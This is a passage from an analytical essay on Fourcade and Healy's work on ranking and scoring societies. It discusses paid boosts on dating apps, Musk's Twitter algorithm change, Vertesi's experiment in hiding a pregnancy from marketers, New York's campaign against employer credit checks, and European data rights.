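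Dating apps are also Viljoen's main example when she argues that selling exemptions undermines a ranking. An app's algorithm estimates how desirable each user is and matches people accordingly, but subscribers can pay to supplement the standing it assigns them. The company is then selling "cheats" against the method it presents as the reason to trust its matches. Viljoen connects this with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", the gradual decline of online services as their owners extract more money from them. She also notes that many people believe Google's search results have become worse because of pressure to place advertisements well.

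Viljoen's logic is sound for the ranking itself, since people can infer less about merit from a position that can be bought. But she offers no evidence on whether users lose faith in the ranking, which may depend largely on what they can see. Users can discount paid profiles and go on trusting the rest if an app marks them clearly. An app that hides the payments makes its ranking less accurate, but the ranking may keep its reputation for some time. Borrowers with credit builder loans also pay for a better record, but they are paying for a chance to show that they can pay on time. The fee did not guarantee a good result, as the 39 percent who paid late show.

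A few people don't need to buy a place because they can manipulate the rules of ranking systems to their own advantage. In their reply, Fourcade and Healy call these people, who are typically very wealthy, "self-organization men". They name nobody there, but the book describes a case that fits. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, he and President Biden both posted about the Super Bowl, and Biden's post drew more attention. Musk reportedly left the game early and had the company's engineers alter the ranking algorithm to promote his own posts more heavily.

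Musk controlled the ranking's rules himself, so "gaming" is the wrong word for what he did. Someone who games a ranking exploits rules that another party controls and can change in response, as Rahman's platform did. Ordinary users could not easily have noticed Musk's change, because a post near the top of a feed looks the same whether readers or engineers put it there. The public learned of it through press reports. Few people own a platform of that size, so the case is weak evidence of how often the rich adjust rankings in their own favor. But the secrecy that companies defend as a protection against gaming would also make such adjustments hard to detect.

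## Opting out and organizing against scores

Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton University, tried to hide her pregnancy from marketing companies. Advertisers want to know who is pregnant because expectant parents will soon choose brands of diapers and bottles that they may keep buying for years. Vertesi (2014), in *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data*, cites a Financial Times report that marketers valued the identity of one pregnant woman as highly as basic personal details about as many as 200 people.

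She paid cash for everything from prenatal vitamins to maternity clothes, and turned down loyalty cards no matter how good the discount. She looked up baby names through Tor, a browser that disguises its users by routing their traffic through foreign servers. She opened an Amazon account under an email address on a private server, had her parcels sent to a locker, and paid with gift cards bought with cash.

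Other people were harder to control. She and her husband asked friends and relatives to post nothing about the baby, but seven months in, an uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message. She deleted the thread and unfriended him. He said he hadn't put it on her wall, and a few weeks later another relative was surprised to learn that Facebook messages weren't private.

Then her husband went to a corner store to buy enough gift cards for a stroller. Fourcade and Healy put the sum at $500 in their 2017 article. A sign behind the cashier warned that the store could limit prepaid card purchases and had to report excessive ones to the authorities. Jürgenmeyer and Krenn (2016) write in a conference note for *Valuation Studies* that the store did report him, but Vertesi mentions only the sign in her own account.

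For Fourcade and Healy, this was the most interesting moment of the experiment. A middle-class person who spends cash in $500 chunks looks like a member of what they call the lumpenscoretariat, people whose scores are too low or records too thin to get good terms. Automated systems tend to treat such spending as criminal. They tell the story of Vertesi, who was trying to be "no place at all", right after that of Fourcade, whose card was declined in Oakland when she was spending out of place. They argue that the fraud model behind that refusal helps to maintain a social boundary.

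The declined card fits this reading better than the gift cards do. A fraud model probably compared Fourcade's purchase with her record, whereas the sign applied to anyone with enough cash, including customers with excellent credit. Nobody inferred anything from the couple's missing data. The experiment is better evidence that hiding takes time, forfeits discounts and strains family relationships. ThinkProgress' *Meet the Woman Who Did Everything in Her Power* reports that even Vertesi doesn't recommend it as a way of life. She could also stop after nine months, unlike people who live on cash because no bank will accept them.

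Fourcade cited the experiment more hopefully in 2021, as an example of "savvy loci of resistance". Jürgenmeyer and Krenn see more promise in TrackMeNot, a browser extension developed by Helen Nissenbaum of New York University, which hides a user's real searches among random ones. This makes the user's search profile less reliable without requiring them to stop searching. But it doesn't hide purchases or prevent relatives from revealing information about the user.

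### Why a unified challenge is hard

If people give away one another's data, they might do better to refuse together, but Fourcade and Healy doubt that they will. In *Tales of light and darkness*, they quote pages 252 and 253 of the book, where they argue that ranking is now so common in every part of life that "a unified challenge" is hard to imagine. They also grant that people often contest particular systems and sometimes abolish them. Krippner quotes the same passage and takes the book to mean that resistance is largely futile. That is a stronger claim, since a campaign could defeat one use of scores without amounting to a unified challenge.

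The argument has four premises:

- People enjoy ordinal systems, often so much that they find them irresistible.
- The systems steer behavior directly, through the design of an app or a well-placed nudge. Nobody has to persuade users of anything, so users have no doctrine to argue against.
- The systems are everywhere, but each works differently. Migozzi quotes the book's remark that classification situations are "local to the markets they are applied in" (p. 260).
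- The systems set people to improving their own position, which makes solidarity harder to imagine, let alone build.

Fourcade and Healy overstate how far enjoyment explains why few people resist scores. It explains why few people want to abolish online maps, but hardly anyone enjoys a credit check. Users overlook a nudge because it steers them without persuading them, but an applicant who loses a job over a credit report usually notices that something went wrong.

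The conclusion depends mainly on the differences between systems and on people's preoccupation with their own position. A tenant, an Uber driver and a credit card applicant face different companies with different rules, so they have no common opponent and no obvious common demand. Someone who can raise a score by paying a bill on time also has a quicker remedy than a political campaign. The ubiquity of scores alone wouldn't prevent organizing, since wage labor was everywhere too and unions organized it.

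In a 2021 article, Fourcade describes another obstacle to organizing. Statistical models put people into groups that shift with the data and have no tangible basis, so the members may never learn that they have anything in common. She thinks organizing them would require fundamentally rethinking what brings people together. Jürgenmeyer and Krenn ask whether a "classification consciousness" could ever form, as class consciousness did among workers, when scores are designed to single people out.

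### Reform, revolt and the wish for Uber

The reviewers in the Journal of Cultural Economy wanted the book to say more about resistance. Michelle Jackson, a sociologist inspired by the utopian tradition in social science, noted that the book proposes no remedies and suggested two. As Fourcade and Healy summarize her, people can reform the system from within, for instance by using it to manage their own weaknesses, or they can revolt by changing who controls data and algorithms and redistributing the profits.

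Fourcade and Healy answer that nobody simply imposed the system from outside, because the power of the gift did much to draw people in. That is a reason to expect a revolt to be unpopular, but not to think it misguided, since people who came for a free map may still want a share of the money. Fourcade and Healy don't really argue otherwise. They say they set policy recommendations aside to study how algorithms shape ideas about who deserves what.

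Rahman asked how people might use ranking tools to return power to individuals and marginalized groups. Fourcade and Healy agreed that this can happen and called his own book on freelancers a prime example. But the freelancers he studied mostly acted individually, taking clients off the platform or looking for work elsewhere. Their tactics are good evidence that people keep some freedom to act under a hidden rating, but little evidence that they can organize against it.

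Juan del Nido's study of the fight between taxis and Uber in Buenos Aires best supports the premise about enjoyment. In Fourcade and Healy's retelling, del Nido asks whether a government can really outlaw something people want very badly. Drivers and passengers felt they should be free to choose, so a ban would have looked like an attack on their freedom. This is a serious obstacle to a ban when the people a system ranks are also its satisfied users. It is much smaller in hiring, where employers buy reports on applicants, who would lose nothing they enjoy if the practice stopped.

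### Movements, followers and leaders

Chorev finds evidence of solidarity in recent movements such as Black Lives Matter, the Palestinian solidarity movement, incels (an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual partners) and the conspiracy movement QAnon. She accepts that identities may be narrowing, but says the book also needs to explain how solidarity emerges within and across them.

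Chorev's cases show that people who live amid constant scoring still form movements. But none of those movements targeted scoring, and Black Lives Matter grew out of race, a category that people recognized long before any algorithm used it. A harder test of her argument would be whether people form a movement when all they share is how a model classifies them. *Keeping score* doesn't discuss her examples.

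Fourcade and Healy complicate their own position in their reply to Migozzi. He had considered the book alongside the historian Robert Paxton's definition of fascism, in which a mass party of committed militants abandons democratic liberties, and asked whether the ordinal society might lead to fascism. They think he was right to ask, and warn that self-organization men, the very rich who can bend ranking systems in their favor, also fund election campaigns, lobby or capture governments and buy media companies. Technology can now mobilize "armies of followers" behind a leader who promises to regenerate a civilization. Fourcade and Healy write that, given what they saw in the United States and China in 2025, the future may be darker than they had imagined a year earlier.

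It seems odd that collective action is so difficult when large followings are so easy to build. The reason may be that followers can each attach themselves to a leader through a feed without knowing or trusting one another, whereas a union or a tenants' campaign needs members who do. Fourcade and Healy point toward this explanation when they discuss hierarchical relations alongside lateral ones, but they don't develop it. If this explanation is right, scoring hinders groups like unions and tenants' campaigns but not the building of followings, which is more dangerous.

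It is uncertain how far this applies outside the United States. Pardo-Guerra suggests that ranking people and products may matter less to the public in some countries. He also expects differences within a country. A porter at a Cambridge college may experience being ranked quite differently from a young service worker in Manchester who finds brunch through Instagram. Where scoring covers less of life, the premise that it is everywhere is weaker, and people have working alternatives available.

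Pardo-Guerra also asked whether the ordinal society was inevitable. Fourcade and Healy replied that things could still change, but that Americans now find it very hard even to imagine alternatives, such as a publicly provided search engine or language model.

### New York's campaign against credit checks

People in New York City organized against one off-label use of credit records and won. New Economy Project, a local nonprofit that works on inequality in finance, launched a coalition in 2012 to stop employers from checking applicants' credit. The coalition eventually included 79 organizations. Shelly Martin of Harlem joined after she found out that employers were turning her down because of her credit report. According to New Economy Project, her debts kept her from getting the job she needed to pay them off.

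The coalition's allies wanted a ban on employer credit checks with no exemptions. Demos, a public policy organization, made the case in an open letter to the mayor and the city council, signed by union leaders, elected officials and community groups. According to the letter, New York employers required credit checks even for dog walkers and cashiers, though no evidence linked a person's credit record to job performance or crime. The checks especially shut out Black and Latino applicants, because they had less wealth to fall back on and predatory lenders had targeted their neighborhoods. Ten states had already restricted the practice, but some of the exemptions were vague enough to cover every job.

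The campaign did not need a classification consciousness, because its supporters came from existing unions, faith groups and civil rights organizations, and its arguments were about race, debt and unemployment. Few of the people involved can have known one another's scores. This partly answers Fourcade's worry about statistical groups, since existing organizations can take up the harm that a score does to their members. Organizing this way works less well for people whom no such group represents.

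The council passed an amended bill by 47 votes to 3 on April 16, 2015, as Hoey reported in *NYC Bans Credit Background Checks* (2015). The Stop Credit Discrimination in Employment Act took effect that September. It bars employers with four or more employees from requesting or using credit histories in employment decisions, but it exempts:

- police officers and people whose jobs require a city Department of Investigation background check;
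- jobs that require bonding (insurance against an employee's dishonesty) or a government security clearance;
- jobs with access to trade secrets or national security information;
- people who run digital security systems or control assets of $10,000 or more.

The campaigners had therefore lost on exemptions. New Economy Project still called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country, and said the city had resisted the credit reporting industry's lobbying to gut it.

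The city advertised the new law in subway cars, bus shelters, nail salons and barbershops with the slogan "You Are More Than Your Credit Score". Jürgenmeyer and Krenn point out that the Spanish version went further, telling readers they were worth more than their credit history.

For the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Use of Exemptions* (2017), officials sent a survey link to more than 5,000 businesses and promoted it widely, and 124 employers replied. Twelve of them had requested or used credit information for hiring or promotion in the previous two years. So had six of the 44 city agencies that replied, four of them for jobs that require a Department of Investigation check. If these answers are typical, the exemptions left only small gaps. But replying was voluntary, and an employer who ran illegal checks had little reason to admit it, even anonymously. The survey also didn't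 count hires, so it can't show whether applicants like Martin found work more easily.

The ban took a decade to reach the rest of the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state law in December 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *New York State to Prohibit Employers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information* (2026) gives its starting date as April 18, 2026. The law follows the city's model, according to Fuchs' *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit*. Fuchs lists the same ten earlier states as the Demos letter, so no other state had joined them in more than ten years.

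This history fits Fourcade and Healy's distinction between challenges to particular systems and a unified challenge fairly well. Organizers beat a well-funded industry on one use of one kind of record, but lenders kept using the same records as before. In her review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba warns that laws aimed at a single company or harm, such as bias in employment, may achieve less than lawyers expect because they do not address the larger change. But the campaign counts against a stronger version of the argument, in which concern for one's own position keeps people from organizing at all, because Martin joined a coalition even though she had good reason to concentrate on repairing her own file.

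### European data rights

In 2017 Fourcade and Healy saw signs of a broader reaction and wondered whether it was the prelude to a "counter-movement", the economic historian Karl Polanyi's term for the way people seek protection when markets reach too far into their lives. Their examples included a 2014 European Court of Justice ruling that confirmed a right to be forgotten online and the sweeping data privacy reforms that the European Parliament adopted in 2016.

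Those reforms became the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It lets people see, correct and in some cases erase the data organizations hold on them. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing them a loan. In December 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

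These rights come closer to a unified challenge than New York's law does, because they apply to banks, employers and online platforms alike. Legislators can evidently write one set of rules for different scoring systems. But a person who requests a file or disputes a decision usually does so alone and about their own case, and Fourcade and Healy think this kind of attention to one's own position weakens solidarity. By 2025 they were less hopeful about regulation in general, and wrote in *Keeping score* that governments had had limited success in curbing the technology companies' power.

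### Social life overflows

Fourcade and Healy qualify their pessimism on page 260, in a passage that *Keeping score* quotes at length. They say scoring is pervasive but not totalizing, because it does not force every action and experience into a single template and "social life tends to overflow the organizational and institutional matrix imposed on it". Since situations are messy and people adjust to circumstances, Fourcade and Healy recommend asking what counts as legitimate action in a given setting, what tools people have, and who benefits.

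Overflow is not the same as resistance, though, because doing something a system was not designed for can still give it more data. When people carried their friendships onto the early web, companies gained what the book calls a "flood tide of sociality" (p. 65) that they could record. Vertesi's uncle overflowed her experiment when he expressed his happiness for her, and Facebook got the news. Members of a tanda long kept their promises to one another outside any credit file, until a nonprofit found a way to report the payments.
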